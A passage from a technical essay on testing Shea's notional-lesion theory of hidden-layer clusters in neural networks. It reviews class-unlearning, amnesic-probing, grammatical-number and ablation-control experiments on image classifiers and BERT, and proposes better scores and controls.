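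| True class | DHP | DH | DP | D | HP | H | P | none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DHP | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| DH | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| DP | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| D | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| HP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| P | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 |

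Overall accuracy is still 50%, and the network still misclassifies only docile animals. But it assigns just one in seven of them to the matched sample's class. It also makes errors on the other properties, such as hairiness, which it gets wrong for four docile animals in seven. This pattern would suggest that the lesion disrupted the processing of docile animals without specifically removing their docility.

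### Two scores

Two numbers summarise what matters in these matrices. The selectivity of damage is the drop in accuracy on inputs with the property minus the drop on inputs without it. It is 1 if the network fails on all the inputs with the property and no others, and 0 if accuracy drops equally on both groups. The rate of matched substitution is the share of new errors on inputs with the property in which the network predicts the matched sample's class.

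Fixing unit 3 at zero in the same network gives a third pattern. DH and DP both become D, while DHP and HP both become "none". The other four classes survive, so overall accuracy is 50% yet again:

| Lesion | Overall accuracy | Selectivity of damage | Matched substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction *a* removed | 50% | 1 − 0 = 1 | 100% |
| Errors spread evenly | 50% | 1 − 0 = 1 | 14% |
| Unit 3 fixed at zero | 50% | 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 | 0% |

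The rate of matched substitution is informative only when the lesion causes a reasonable number of errors. If a lesion causes three errors among 280 docile animals and all three are assigned to the matched class, the rate is 100%, even though the lesion has barely changed the network's output.

Both scores also depend on the origin. With the grand mean as the origin, each docile animal and its matched sample land halfway between their old positions. The two classes in each pair still get the same answer, so overall accuracy can't exceed 50%, but a slight bias in the output weights determines which class the network picks. If it picked the docile class every time, it would get all the docile animals right and all the others wrong, and the selectivity would be −1. The lesion would have removed the same distinction, but an experimenter looking only for errors on docile animals would miss the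 effect.

Medler and colleagues counted the kinds of error after each lesion as well as the total. Their logic network had three output units, and they forced each one to a yes or no, which allows eight answers. Eight classes with seven wrong answers each would give 56 kinds of error, the maximum they report. Removing unit H6 caused 192 errors of only 6 kinds. The errors were clearly concentrated, but the count doesn't show whether they were the kinds that a particular account of H6 would predict.

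### Related scores for language models

Huang and colleagues use two similar scores, but swap information instead of deleting it. While the model processes "Paris is in the continent of", they replace the part of the activation vector thought to encode the continent with the value it has for Tokyo. Their Cause score is how often the answer changes as predicted, here from "Europe" to "Asia". Their Iso score is how often other attributes stay the same, so that the model still completes "People in Paris speak" with "French".

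The best method, trained to meet both conditions at once, averaged 60.1% across the two scores on unseen entities, while replacing the whole activation vector averaged 40.5%. An intervention that changed nothing would average about 50%, because it would fail to change the target attribute but preserve all the others. This is a good reason to report damage to the target and damage to everything else separately.

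Some pairs of attributes were hard to separate with any of the five methods that used labels or predicted answers for training. Changing a city's country tended to change its language, and changing its latitude tended to change its longitude. Language and continent were easier to separate. Damage outside the target may therefore occur because the network doesn't represent the two properties separately, rather than because the experimenter chose a bad direction. In that case, Shea's prediction that other inputs will be unaffected would fail because of how the network represents those properties.

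*MIB* (2025) reports a similar measure, interchange intervention accuracy, for Gemma-2 2B. It is the share of swaps after which the model gives the answer the hypothesis predicts. When the target was a city's country, swapping the full activation vector scored around 50% or lower. A method that searches for a suitable subspace scored much higher in the middle layers.

Karvonen and colleagues prefer removal to swapping. They argue that changing a few of the directions that carry a concept can be enough to change a model's behaviour, whereas removal eliminates the concept's influence only if the experimenter has found all those directions. For each class, they train a separate classifier, called a probe, on the activations. They then delete the directions most relevant to one class and check that only that class's probe becomes less accurate. This resembles checking whether damage is selective,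 but it tests the probes instead of the model's own answers, and a model might not use the information that a probe can detect.

### When the property doesn't match an output class

In the eight-class example, each output class specifies whether the animal is docile. Shea also allows clusters to represent categories that are broader than the output classes or cut across them, and the scoring has to change for these. If an experimenter removed the vowel cluster from a simplified NETtalk with one output unit per speech sound, errors should appear on many vowel sounds at once, so the selectivity score has to compare all vowels with all consonants. An index that compares the worst-affected sound with the rest could be close to zero even if the lesion worked perfectly.

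No consonant differs from a given vowel only in not being a vowel, so there is no matched sample, but the errors should still be predictable. If the output units for vowels all give the vowel direction the same weight, removing it lowers their weighted sums by the same amount. Their order doesn't change, so any vowel the network newly misclassifies must be mistaken for a consonant. The network may still classify some vowels correctly because the evidence for that particular sound is strong enough on its own. The experimenter can then check whether the correct vowel's lead over the highest-scoring consonant has shrunk.

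A cluster that cuts across the output classes can affect some members of each. If the network classified animals by species, and docility affected some of its answers, removing docility might cause errors on the docile members of many species. A table of errors by species would look like mild damage everywhere. If the network only classified animals as pets or not, a docile, hairy pet and its matched sample would have the same correct answer, so treating one as the other would cause no error. The rate of matched substitution is therefore informative only where the two correct answers differ.

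### Right answers from wrong clusters

Shea notes that a network can occasionally reach the right answer through a mistake in the hidden layer. An input that isn't docile might fall in the docile cluster, and the next layer might still classify it correctly. After the lesion, the network could misclassify that input, which would look like damage outside the target. The network could also still correctly classify a docile animal that fell outside the cluster. The experimenter should therefore record both whether each input has the property and whether it fell in the cluster.

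The lesion should also correct some errors. Suppose a bad-tempered, hairy pet falls in the DHP cluster, so the intact network misclassifies it as docile. Removing the docile direction moves it to the HP cluster, which corrects the error. This follows from the same reasoning as Shea's prediction about compound clusters, although he doesn't mention it. Counting only new errors would discard this evidence, so inputs that the intact network misclassified need a separate count.

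### Unequal classes

The lesion that left 50% accuracy would leave 20% if 80% of the test animals were docile, and 90% if 10% were docile. Averaging the two classes' accuracies gives 50% in both cases.

The 14% baseline for matched substitution assumes that errors are equally likely to go to any wrong class, but many networks predict common classes more often when the evidence is weak. If most animals in training had none of the three properties, almost any damage might turn D into "none", which is also the class of D's matched sample. Errors from DHP to HP would be much better evidence. A fairer baseline is the share of errors on the same class that go to the matched class after other lesions, such as removing control directions.

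The pattern can also vary between networks. Meyes and colleagues measured how much the drop in accuracy on each digit varied from one deleted unit to another in 20 networks. Large variation suggests that a few units carry much of the information about that digit. The networks differed on this measure, so a confusion matrix from one of them may not be typical. A test of Shea's theory should therefore use several separately trained networks.

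### Properties without matched samples

Some properties can't be absent on their own. Every city is on some continent, so deleting the continent direction from the activation for Paris gives no obvious prediction about which wrong answer should follow. The method of Huang and colleagues does give a prediction because it swaps in another city's value, such as Tokyo's, so it is better suited to properties with several possible values. Swapping also keeps that part of the activation at a value that a real input produces.

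In other cases the matched sample is possible but missing from the training set. Suppose the network had never seen a hairy pet that wasn't docile, and had no output unit for one. Removing docility would still move DHP to where HP would have been, which is equally far from the centroids of H, P and DHP. So Shea's prediction doesn't determine which answer the network should give, and if the network still answered DHP, that wouldn't be evidence that the lesion had failed.

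## What removal by projection has shown in trained networks

Nobody appears to have published a test of the notional lesion as Shea proposed it, which would involve finding the clusters in a hidden layer, projecting one out and comparing the errors with the answers to matched samples. The closest experiments use labels instead of clusters to choose which directions to remove. They remove a class of image, a part of speech or grammatical number from a trained network and count the wrong answers. The results fit several of Shea's predictions, but none of the experiments tests the one about matched samples.

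### Forgetting a class of image

*Deep Unlearning* (Kodge, Saha and Roy, 2023) describes a way to make an image classifier forget one class without retraining, which a company might need when people ask it to delete their data. The method changes the weights much as Shea's does. For each layer, it finds the directions that the unwanted class's activation vectors mostly occupy and removes whatever they share with the other classes' vectors. It then multiplies the weights by I − P, where P is the matrix for what remains. This weakens directions by different amounts instead of deleting them outright, so it is a softened projection. The method changes every linear and convolutional layer, whereas Shea's lesion affects one.

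They tried it on two convolutional networks, VGG11 and ResNet18, and on a Vision Transformer. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small colour photographs with 10 and 100 classes, and the ImageNet networks distinguish 1,000. Each row averages ten separate removals:

| Network and images | Accuracy on the removed class | Accuracy on the other classes |
|---|---|---|
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 91.6% → 0% | 91.6% → 91.8% |
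| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 94.9% → 0.03% | 94.9% → 94.2% |
| VGG11, CIFAR-100 | 67.0% → 0.3% | 69.2% → 65.9% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 74.3% → 0.3% | 76.6% → 73.6% |
| VGG11, ImageNet | 72.6% → 0.6% | 68.6% → 66.4% |
| Vision Transformer, ImageNet | 80.6% → 0.2% | 80.0% → 78.5% |

The middle column supports the prediction that the network will do no better than chance on the removed cluster less strongly than it appears to, because the method's settings were chosen partly to lower accuracy on that class. Two constants control how hard the method suppresses the class, and Kodge and colleagues searched for the pair that maximised accuracy on the other classes multiplied by the error rate on the unwanted one. A setting that still classified half of the unwanted images correctly would lose half its score, so the search was likely to end near 0%. They also point out that anyone could reach 0% by giving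 the class's output unit a large negative bias, which would leave the hidden layers unchanged.

The right-hand column is more informative because it shows that one can suppress a class almost completely while lowering accuracy on the others by about three points or less, on average. Kodge and colleagues compared their method with five other unlearning methods, which doesn't show what removing random directions would do. Still, random damage severe enough to bring one class to 0% would be very unlikely to leave the others within three points of where they started.

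### Where the cats went

When Kodge and colleagues removed the cat class from a VGG11 network trained on CIFAR-10, the network classified many of the cat images as other animals, mostly as dogs. Before the removal, it had also confused cats with dogs more than with any other class. A network trained from scratch without cat images also classified many cats as dogs.

This is what we should expect if removal sends activation vectors to the nearest remaining region. It is weaker evidence for Shea's claim that the network will treat an input in cluster *a* + *b* + *c* as it treated those in *b* + *c*. To support that claim, someone would have to show before the removal that the cat vectors are a sum of parts, and that subtracting one part gives the dog vectors. Nobody showed this, and dogs differ from cats by more than the lack of one property.

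Dogs were also the only class with fewer correct answers after the removal. To see why, Kodge and colleagues repeated the removal nine times, each time leaving one of the nine remaining classes out of the sample used to determine what to spare. Leaving out dogs lowered accuracy on dogs by 13.7 points. No other class lost more than 1.7 points when they left it out. So the method spares similar classes largely because it has examples of them. A plain notional lesion uses no such examples and would probably lower accuracy on dogs more.

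On ImageNet, removing a class also reduced accuracy on similar classes that the method was meant to protect. Kodge and colleagues removed the Tibetan terrier, one of 118 dog breeds in the collection, and measured accuracy on the five classes that the network most often confused with it. Accuracy on those five fell from 63.6% to 14.4% in VGG11 and from 80.8% to 54.4% in the Vision Transformer. Average accuracy on all the remaining classes fell by only 3.3 and 1.1 points, respectively. In VGG11, the five classes account for only about 0.25 of the 3.3 points, since they are five of 999, so the removal must have reduced accuracy on many others too. Shea's prediction that the network will handle other inputs about as well as before therefore holds on average but fails badly for the classes most similar to the target.

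Removal should also correct a few errors, since an image that the intact network wrongly called a cat must now get another answer. When Kodge and colleagues removed cats, no other class except dogs lost correct answers, and the CIFAR-10 average for VGG11 rose by 0.2 points. Taking away one of the available answers would produce a gain this small even if nothing changed in the hidden layers.

More recently, *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) tested whether networks can recover a forgotten class. It used ten-class networks that had been trained further to forget one class, which lowered accuracy on that class to between 5% and 11%. A relearning procedure raised it to between 47% and 68%. Where a stronger version of the training had lowered accuracy to 0% or nearly 0%, relearning raised it to between 11% and 33%. These networks forgot through training rather than projection, so the figures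 may not carry over to projection. But they show that a network can fail on nearly every image of a class while keeping much of what it needs to recognise them.

### Removing parts of speech from BERT

The best-known experiment of this kind on language is in *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020). By then many researchers had trained classifiers to read grammatical properties from the activations of language models, and some took high accuracy to mean that the model used the property. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) explains the mistake by analogy with block letters thrown into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment might be able to work out the word from the ripples, even though the word plays no role in how the pond behaves.

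Elazar and colleagues removed the property and checked whether the model got worse at its own task. The model was BERT, which predicts a word from the text on both sides of it. They took the vectors from its last hidden layer, removed everything that INLP's classifiers could find about a property, and passed the result to the layer that picks the word. As a control they removed the same number of random directions. In this version of the test the word to predict is visible in the input, so the intact model gets about 94% right:

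| Property removed | Directions removed | Accuracy of a classifier before removal | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels (each word's grammatical role) | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine parts of speech (45 classes) | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse parts of speech (12 classes) | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
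| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest example of information that a classifier can decode but the model seems not to use. A classifier could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the most common answer, but removing this information very slightly improved word prediction. Elazar and colleagues also report almost no correlation between classifier accuracy and the damage from removal (a rank correlation of 0.085 across the six properties).

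Six properties are too few for that correlation to be strong evidence. In the table, the properties whose removal did the most damage are also those for which INLP removed the most directions, in the same order. BERT's activation vectors have 768 entries, so removing 738 directions left the model very little to work with, whatever those directions encoded. Elazar and colleagues say that the different numbers make it hard to rank the properties by importance. The gap between the last two columns is a better guide. It is 44 points for fine parts of speech and 28 for coarse ones, but only 5 for dependency labels.

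A second control checks whether INLP removed anything besides the property. Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model as extra input and retrained only the final step. Accuracy returned to above 92% for every property except dependency labels, where it reached 74%. For those, INLP had evidently removed something that the labels couldn't replace.

### Which words went wrong

Elazar and colleagues ran a harder version of the test in which they masked the word, so that BERT had to infer it from context. The intact model then gets 57% right. Removing coarse parts of speech lowered this to 33%, compared with 55% after removing random directions, and the damage fell very unevenly:

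| Correct word is a | Intact | Parts of speech removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| conjunction | 78.0% | 4.3% | 72.9% |
| particle | 96.4% | 18.7% | 95.7% |
| determiner | 82.3% | 16.6% | 83.5% |
| verb | 46.7% | 35.0% | 44.9% |
| noun | 42.9% | 34.3% | 38.9% |

English has only a handful of determiners, so identifying a missing word as a determiner leaves few candidates, while identifying it as a noun leaves thousands. This would explain why the removal affected function words most, although BERT may also represent their categories more strongly.

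BERT's wrong answers fit the removed property. In the examples that Elazar and colleagues inspected, "and" became "rotate" and "a" became "final". They then ran an automatic tagger over BERT's answers for 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks. The number of answers that were nouns or verbs rose from 200 (1.6%) before the removal to 3,982 (31%) after it. This number would have stayed low if the lesion had only made BERT choose worse words of the right kind. The result is the same sort of evidence as vowels turning into consonants after the loss of a vowel cluster, and it comes closest among these experiments to inferring from the errors what was removed.

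Removing all part-of-speech information doesn't isolate one cluster, because every word has a part of speech and so no unaffected group is left for comparison. Elazar and colleagues therefore also removed single distinctions, such as the one between determiners and all other words. Overall accuracy fell by 5.9 points when they removed the distinction for determiners, 3.9 for punctuation, 1.4 for verbs and 1.2 for nouns, while removing random directions lowered it by at most 0.9. These losses are measured over all words together. To test Shea's prediction, we would need to know how much of the 5.9-point loss came from determiners.

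The effect also depends on the layer. Phrase boundaries had no use at the last layer in the unmasked test, but removing them from the middle layers slightly affected the prediction of masked words. Later layers could repair some of the damage. With the words visible, removing coarse parts of speech from any of the first seven layers lowered a classifier's accuracy in later layers by only 6 to 13 points. A lesion in one layer can therefore have little effect on the network's answers even if the network uses the removed property.

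### One direction per class

INLP is a poor stand-in for a notional lesion because it removes so much. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with methods that remove one direction per class. One of them was Mean Projection, which for a single class is the same as Shea's lesion with the grand mean as origin. They removed the directions for all the classes of a property at once, which meant 41 directions for dependency labels and 45 and 12 for the two schemes of parts of speech. The figures are BERT's accuracy with the word visible, with the random control in brackets:

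| Method | Dependency labels | Fine parts of speech | Coarse parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| INLP | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean Projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

The results are much easier to interpret with Mean Projection and LEACE. Removing 45 random directions lowered BERT's accuracy by less than half a point, whereas removing the 45 directions for fine parts of speech lowered it by 29 points. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues restored the labels, accuracy recovered to about 97% for all three properties. They report a single run of each experiment but say that repeated runs gave similar results.

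INLP failed its control for two of the three properties, since removing random directions did more damage than removing the chosen ones. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that INLP can't establish a causal link for those two properties. They don't discuss a simpler reason for the failure. They ran INLP with 779 directions for dependency labels, and 779 random directions will almost certainly span all 768 dimensions and leave nothing once removed. The resulting accuracy of 4.67% matches what Elazar and colleagues reported in their masked test after a removal that left no information.

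INLP's directions overlapped and removed less than the random ones. In the masked version of the rerun, removing 738 INLP directions reduced the number of independent dimensions in the data by 425. The resulting vectors had an average cosine of 0.50 with the originals, compared with 0.19 after removing 738 random directions. The control was therefore a larger lesion than the treatment, so we can't tell from its greater damage whether BERT uses dependency labels. A fair control has to match what the lesion removes, and removing the same number of directions doesn't ensure this.

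A control that removes random directions should use more than one random draw. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found that different random choices of directions gave very different results. An experimenter who relied on a single draw could wrongly conclude that a feature doesn't matter.

Mean Projection did more damage than LEACE to every property, by 3 to 7 points. Part of the extra damage may occur because Mean Projection disturbs other properties more than LEACE does. If so, a notional lesion in its original orthogonal form should do similar extra damage.

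### Singular and plural

Parts of speech help in predicting words, but the task doesn't strictly require them. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) uses a task that does require grammatical number. Given a sentence such as "The boy that holds the keys [blank] to the movies", BERT must assign a higher probability to "goes" than to "go". To succeed, it has to use the singular number of "boy" and ignore "keys".

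Lasri and colleagues used INLP to remove number from one layer at a time, either from the activation vector at the noun's position or from the one at the position of the masked verb. The figures are the resulting losses of accuracy in percentage points, for some of the layers:

| Layer | Number removed from the noun | Number removed from the masked verb |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 32 | 4 |
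| 3 | 29 | 1 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

Removing random directions lowered performance by up to 6 points at layer 0 and by at most 1 point in any later layer. INLP removed between 1 and 70 directions, few enough for this control to be meaningful.

The two columns show that in the early layers only the noun carries the information about its number. By layer 9 the model has passed this information to the verb's position, and deleting it from the noun no longer does any harm. Yet a classifier can read the noun's number almost perfectly in every layer, including the last four. This suggests that a network may not use what we can decode from it, and the evidence is stronger than the correlation over six properties because the property, model and task stay the same and only the layer changes.

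Lasri and colleagues also removed the directions they had found for verbs from the noun, which did no harm, and the noun directions from the masked verb, which did very little. BERT apparently represents "plural" in different directions for nouns and verbs. A classifier trained on both kinds of word could still identify number in both, but removing its directions impaired the task at the noun and hardly at all at the masked verb. An experimenter who labels a direction "plural" because it separates plural words from singular ones might therefore remove something the model doesn't use at the position being tested.

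Of these experiments, this one comes closest to having matched samples, because "boy" and "boys" differ in little except number. But the model has only two possible answers, so every error on a plural subject is the correct answer for a singular one, and the rate of matched substitution is 100% whatever the lesion did. A more informative test could allow BERT to predict any word in its vocabulary, remove number from "boys", and check whether the predictions now match those originally given for "boy". It could also check the reverse, because the lesion merges singular and plural and might instead make the predictions for "boy" match those for "boys".

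### Learned features and quantities

Sparse autoencoders supply directions without labels or clusters, but Karvonen and colleagues scored the deletion of these directions by probes instead of by the model's answers. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures a classifier's answers on pictures of aircraft, but the experimenters altered the image instead of the network. For each learned feature, they blurred the part of the picture that activated it most and compared this with blurring a random part.

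Blurring a single small patch rarely changed the predicted class. When the experimenters blurred a larger area around the patch, the probability of the correct class fell by 0.32 on average, against 0.06 for random areas of the same kind. The feature's activation fell by 1.58, against 0.29. The features therefore respond to parts of the picture that the classifier needs. But blurring an engine, for example, removes it from the input of every unit in the network, so the drop in probability can't show that the classifier depends on this particular feature. Testing that would require deleting the feature while leaving the picture intact.

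*Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026) uses a design much closer to a notional lesion. The experimenters removed the subspace that encodes one quantity from a layer of an image network, using the grand mean as the origin, and kept the weights of the decoders that read quantities from the layer fixed. As a control, they removed random subspaces of the same dimension. They also compared the damage to other quantities with the angles between the subspaces. This comparison is directly relevant to the dogs and terriers, because overlap between directions could explain the damage to similar classes.

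The paper also sensibly counts damage only in cases where the decoder did better before the removal than a constant guess at the median, since otherwise it had no useful accuracy to lose. However, the errors measured are the decoders', so even a perfect result would show only what information the layer makes available, not how the network uses it.

### What a direct test still needs

In studies that lesion "clusters", the clusters are sometimes groups of units. Suresh and Carter, in *Using pre-trained neural networks to validate the impact of distinct clusters*, grouped the units of the image classifier AlexNet by how similarly they responded, and deleted whole groups. Some deletions lowered sensitivity to living things or to inanimate objects by 0.6 to 0.8 while sparing the other category. The effect size is partly a result of how they chose the number of clusters, since they picked the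 one that gave the largest difference. More importantly, they lesioned many units at once rather than performing a notional lesion.

The class removals of Kodge and colleagues come closest to deleting a cluster in Shea's sense, if each class forms one cluster, which they didn't test. A direct test would be to cluster the vectors of a single layer without using the labels, write down what each cluster represents, project one out, and only then examine the errors. The result would matter most for clusters that don't match any output class, because the labels can't supply the direction to project out.

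A toy problem that Kodge and colleagues built could provide matched samples. Its four classes lie at the corners of a square, so each combines left or right with top or bottom. They removed a whole corner, and the network assigned that region to the neighbouring classes. A new experiment could instead remove the left–right direction from the hidden layer. If the layer represents the two properties separately and adds them, the network should then treat each class on the right like the one directly to its left. The errors should be different if the layer represents four unrelated corners. The network is small enough to train many times, and the experiment would show whether Shea's most specific prediction ever holds outside an example constructed to satisfy it.

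The first five rows of this table are Shea's own predictions. The last two follow from his account:

| Prediction | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The network does no better than chance on inputs from the removed cluster. | Kodge and colleagues reached 0% to 0.6% on removed image classes, after tuning the method to do so. | Supported for labelled classes; untested for clusters found without labels |
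| It also fails on new inputs that have the property. | The same removals used a small sample of training images and worked on test images. | Supported, with the same limit |
| It handles other inputs about as well as before. | Other classes lost about 3 points or less on average, but five classes similar to the Tibetan terrier fell from 63.6% to 14.4% in one network. | True on average, false for similar classes |
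| It treats inputs in *a* + *b* + *c* as it used to treat those in *b* + *c*. | Most cats became dogs, but nobody derived this from the vectors beforehand. In the task of Lasri and colleagues, only one wrong answer was possible. | **Untested** |
| Deleting a unit that plays no significant part in any cluster makes little or no difference. | Random directions cost BERT less than half a point in the tests of Mean Projection and LEACE by Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, but a random direction isn't an idle unit. | **Untested** by these experiments |
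| Errors cross the boundary of the removed category. | Elazar and colleagues saw nouns and verbs replace function words in 31% of cases, up from 1.6%. | Supported for parts of speech as a whole |
| The lesion corrects errors on inputs that had wrongly fallen in the cluster. | Accuracy on the remaining classes rose very slightly in one network, which losing an available answer could also explain. | **Untested** |

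## Checking that the errors come from the cluster removed

A lesion can produce the predicted errors even if the removed direction has little to do with the inferred property. It can also produce no errors even though the network relies on that property. Most causes of these misleading results leave signs in the data that an experimenter can look for.

### Activations that no input produces

When a lesion produces activation vectors unlike those that occurred during training, that difference alone may cause errors, even if the network didn't need what the lesion removed.

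Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of harm from replacing part of an activation. Deletion takes away information the network needed, and only this harm shows what the replaced part contributed. Spoofing adds false information, so the network treats the input as a different one or has to process a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

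To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson use optimal ablation, which replaces a component with whichever constant keeps the network's output closest to normal. Every constant removes the same information, so any extra damage from using zero or the mean must come from spoofing. They tested GPT-2 small, a language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the apple to". For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zero, 18% as much as the component's value on another, randomly chosen input, and 33% as much as the mean. So for a typical component, about two thirds of the damage from using the mean came from spoofing.

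A notional lesion needs only one such constant, *c*, which is the component along *u* that every lesioned vector receives:

*h*′ = *h* − (*u* · *h*)*u* + *cu*

In the invented network with two hidden units, fixing unit 1 at any value between 0.45 and 0.6 keeps all four answers right. When the experimenter removes the direction of the cluster containing A and B, no constant put in its place keeps all four right, because A's weighted sum is then the lowest of the four, so those errors come from the deletion. The best constant depends on the mix of inputs, so the experimenter should fit it on balanced classes.

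Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common interventions all moved activations away from the natural distribution. A change that the next layer's weights ignore can't affect the output, so they don't regard this shift as harmful in itself. The danger is that an unnatural vector can activate a unit that is inactive for every real input. In a small circuit they constructed, adding the difference between two class means to the members of class B makes the circuit classify them as A. For one member, this happens only because such a unit activates. When they moved the altered vector to the nearest mixture of natural A vectors, the effect disappeared. Projecting out the same difference, with the grand mean as origin, leaves that unit inactive.

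An experimenter can run the lesioned vectors through the next layer and list any units that become active for the first time. The experimenter can also measure how far each lesioned vector lies from its nearest natural neighbour. If the errors occur mainly on the most distant vectors, disruption is the more likely cause. The experimenter should vary the test inputs, because Grant and colleagues show that the same alteration can be harmless in one context and change the answer in another.

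### Control directions

The random controls in amnesic probing removed the same number of directions as the lesions they were compared with, but that number is a poor measure of a lesion's size. A random direction in a layer of *n* units accounts for, on average, 1/*n* of the layer's variance. In Bullinaria's 300-unit reading model that is 0.33%, whereas the first principal component accounts for 9.6%, about 29 times as much. Removing that component would probably do more damage than removing a random direction, whatever the component encodes.

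A fairer control removes the same variance. The variance along *u* is *u* · Σ*u*, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. With the grand mean as origin, this is also the average squared distance that the lesion moves the activation vectors. To build a matched control:

1. Project *u* out of the recorded vectors and find the principal components of what remains.
2. Pick one component with more variance than *u* and one with less.
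3. Mix the two until the variance matches.

If the lesion removes a variance of 3 and the two components have variances of 8 and 0.5, the control takes a third of its squared length from the first and two thirds from the second, which gives it a variance of 8/3 + 1/3 = 3. Different pairs give different controls. If no remaining component has as much variance as *u*, the experimenter can remove several weaker ones whose variances add up to that of *u*.

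The number of controls limits how strong the conclusion can be. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) projects out the direction that a classifier used to read depth in a vision transformer, and compares the damage with that from projecting out each of 10 random directions. If all directions were equally important, the chosen one would still do the most damage 9% of the time (1 in 11). *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026) compares removing 140 channels with removing each of 500 random sets of 140, which lowers that probability to 0.2%. These controls match the number of directions or channels removed, but not their variance.

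Finding much less damage than in the controls is also informative. The denoising study uses such a comparison to test whether the channels that respond to an illusion affect the reconstructed image less than other channels do. If so, the network's output depends on them less than on an average channel, however strongly they respond.

*From Edges to Depth* also removes the direction in steps of a tenth, from none to all of it. Small removals keep the vectors close to natural ones. If the network misclassifies inputs from the removed cluster first and the others much later, the lesion is probably removing something specific. If errors appear in every class at once near full removal, general disruption is more likely.

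### Removing too little or too much

The network may keep giving right answers because the lesion did not remove all the information about the property. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, deleted the direction that a linear classifier had found for a property, then trained a new classifier on the altered activations. The new classifier regained the original accuracy in every case tested, even after Jiang deleted every direction that the first one used, because the information was also present elsewhere in the layer. Jiang concludes that neither a large drop in task accuracy nor a tiny one shows whether the model needed the property.

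This is convincing for tiny drops. A large drop still shows something if it far exceeds the drop from matched controls, namely that the network uses the component along *u*, whether or not it could have found the property elsewhere. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* makes a similar distinction. Damage to a decoder with fixed weights measures how much that decoder relied on the removed subspace, not whether a refitted decoder could recover the quantity. The layers above a lesion also have fixed weights. The two tests together therefore give four possible results:

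| | New classifiers can't recover the property | New classifiers can recover it |
|---|---|---|
| **Many more errors than with controls** | The network uses what the lesion removed, and no other copy is apparent. | The network uses what the lesion removed, but other copies exist. |
| **No more errors than with controls** | The network probably doesn't need the property from this layer. | Inconclusive, because the network may be using another copy. |

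The new classifiers should include a small neural network as well as a linear one, because failure to recover the property is stronger evidence of its removal when the classifiers are more powerful. Jiang's method tests linear classifiers and leaves open how to remove a property that a network encodes nonlinearly.

Jiang replaced the single-direction removal with INLP and compared it with removing random subspaces of the same dimension. Representations that had seemed to play no role in the task now appeared to account for most of the network's performance on it. This may be right, but INLP can delete other properties along with the target, and subspaces of equal dimension can contain very different amounts of variance.

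A lesion that removes too much can cause errors unrelated to the target. It may remove other properties because their directions overlap with the target's, because they occur together with the target, or because the method found a mixture of properties. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes a test designed to make it as easy as possible for a classifier to learn only the target's features. The trained classifiers still gave some weight to other features, so removing the classifiers' directions would have damaged those features too.

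To check whether the lesion also removed information about other labelled properties, the experimenter can measure how well new classifiers recover those properties before and after it. The errors should also persist when the examples are split by other properties. If removing "docile" causes errors on docile animals only when they are hairy, the network may have lost information about hair.

### Compensation by later layers

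A lesion can also remove the right thing and still cause few errors because later layers make up for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they removed one of a language model's attention layers, which pass information between word positions, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and could have taught a network to cope with damage.

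They also found that late layers normally lower the score of the model's most likely answer. If a lesion weakens that answer, these layers may lower its score by less. Suppose the lesion directly lowers the right answer's score by 3, and a later layer that normally subtracts 2 now subtracts nothing. The score then falls by only 1, and the network may still answer correctly.

To detect compensation by later layers, researchers can run the lesioned network while holding those layers' outputs at the values they had for the same input in the intact network. In this example, the full loss of 3 then appears. The frozen outputs may not fit the lesioned activations, so the matched control directions need to be tested with the outputs frozen too. This compensation requires another hidden layer after the lesion, so it can't happen in a network with a single hidden layer, although the remaining units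 in that layer can still make up for the removed ones.

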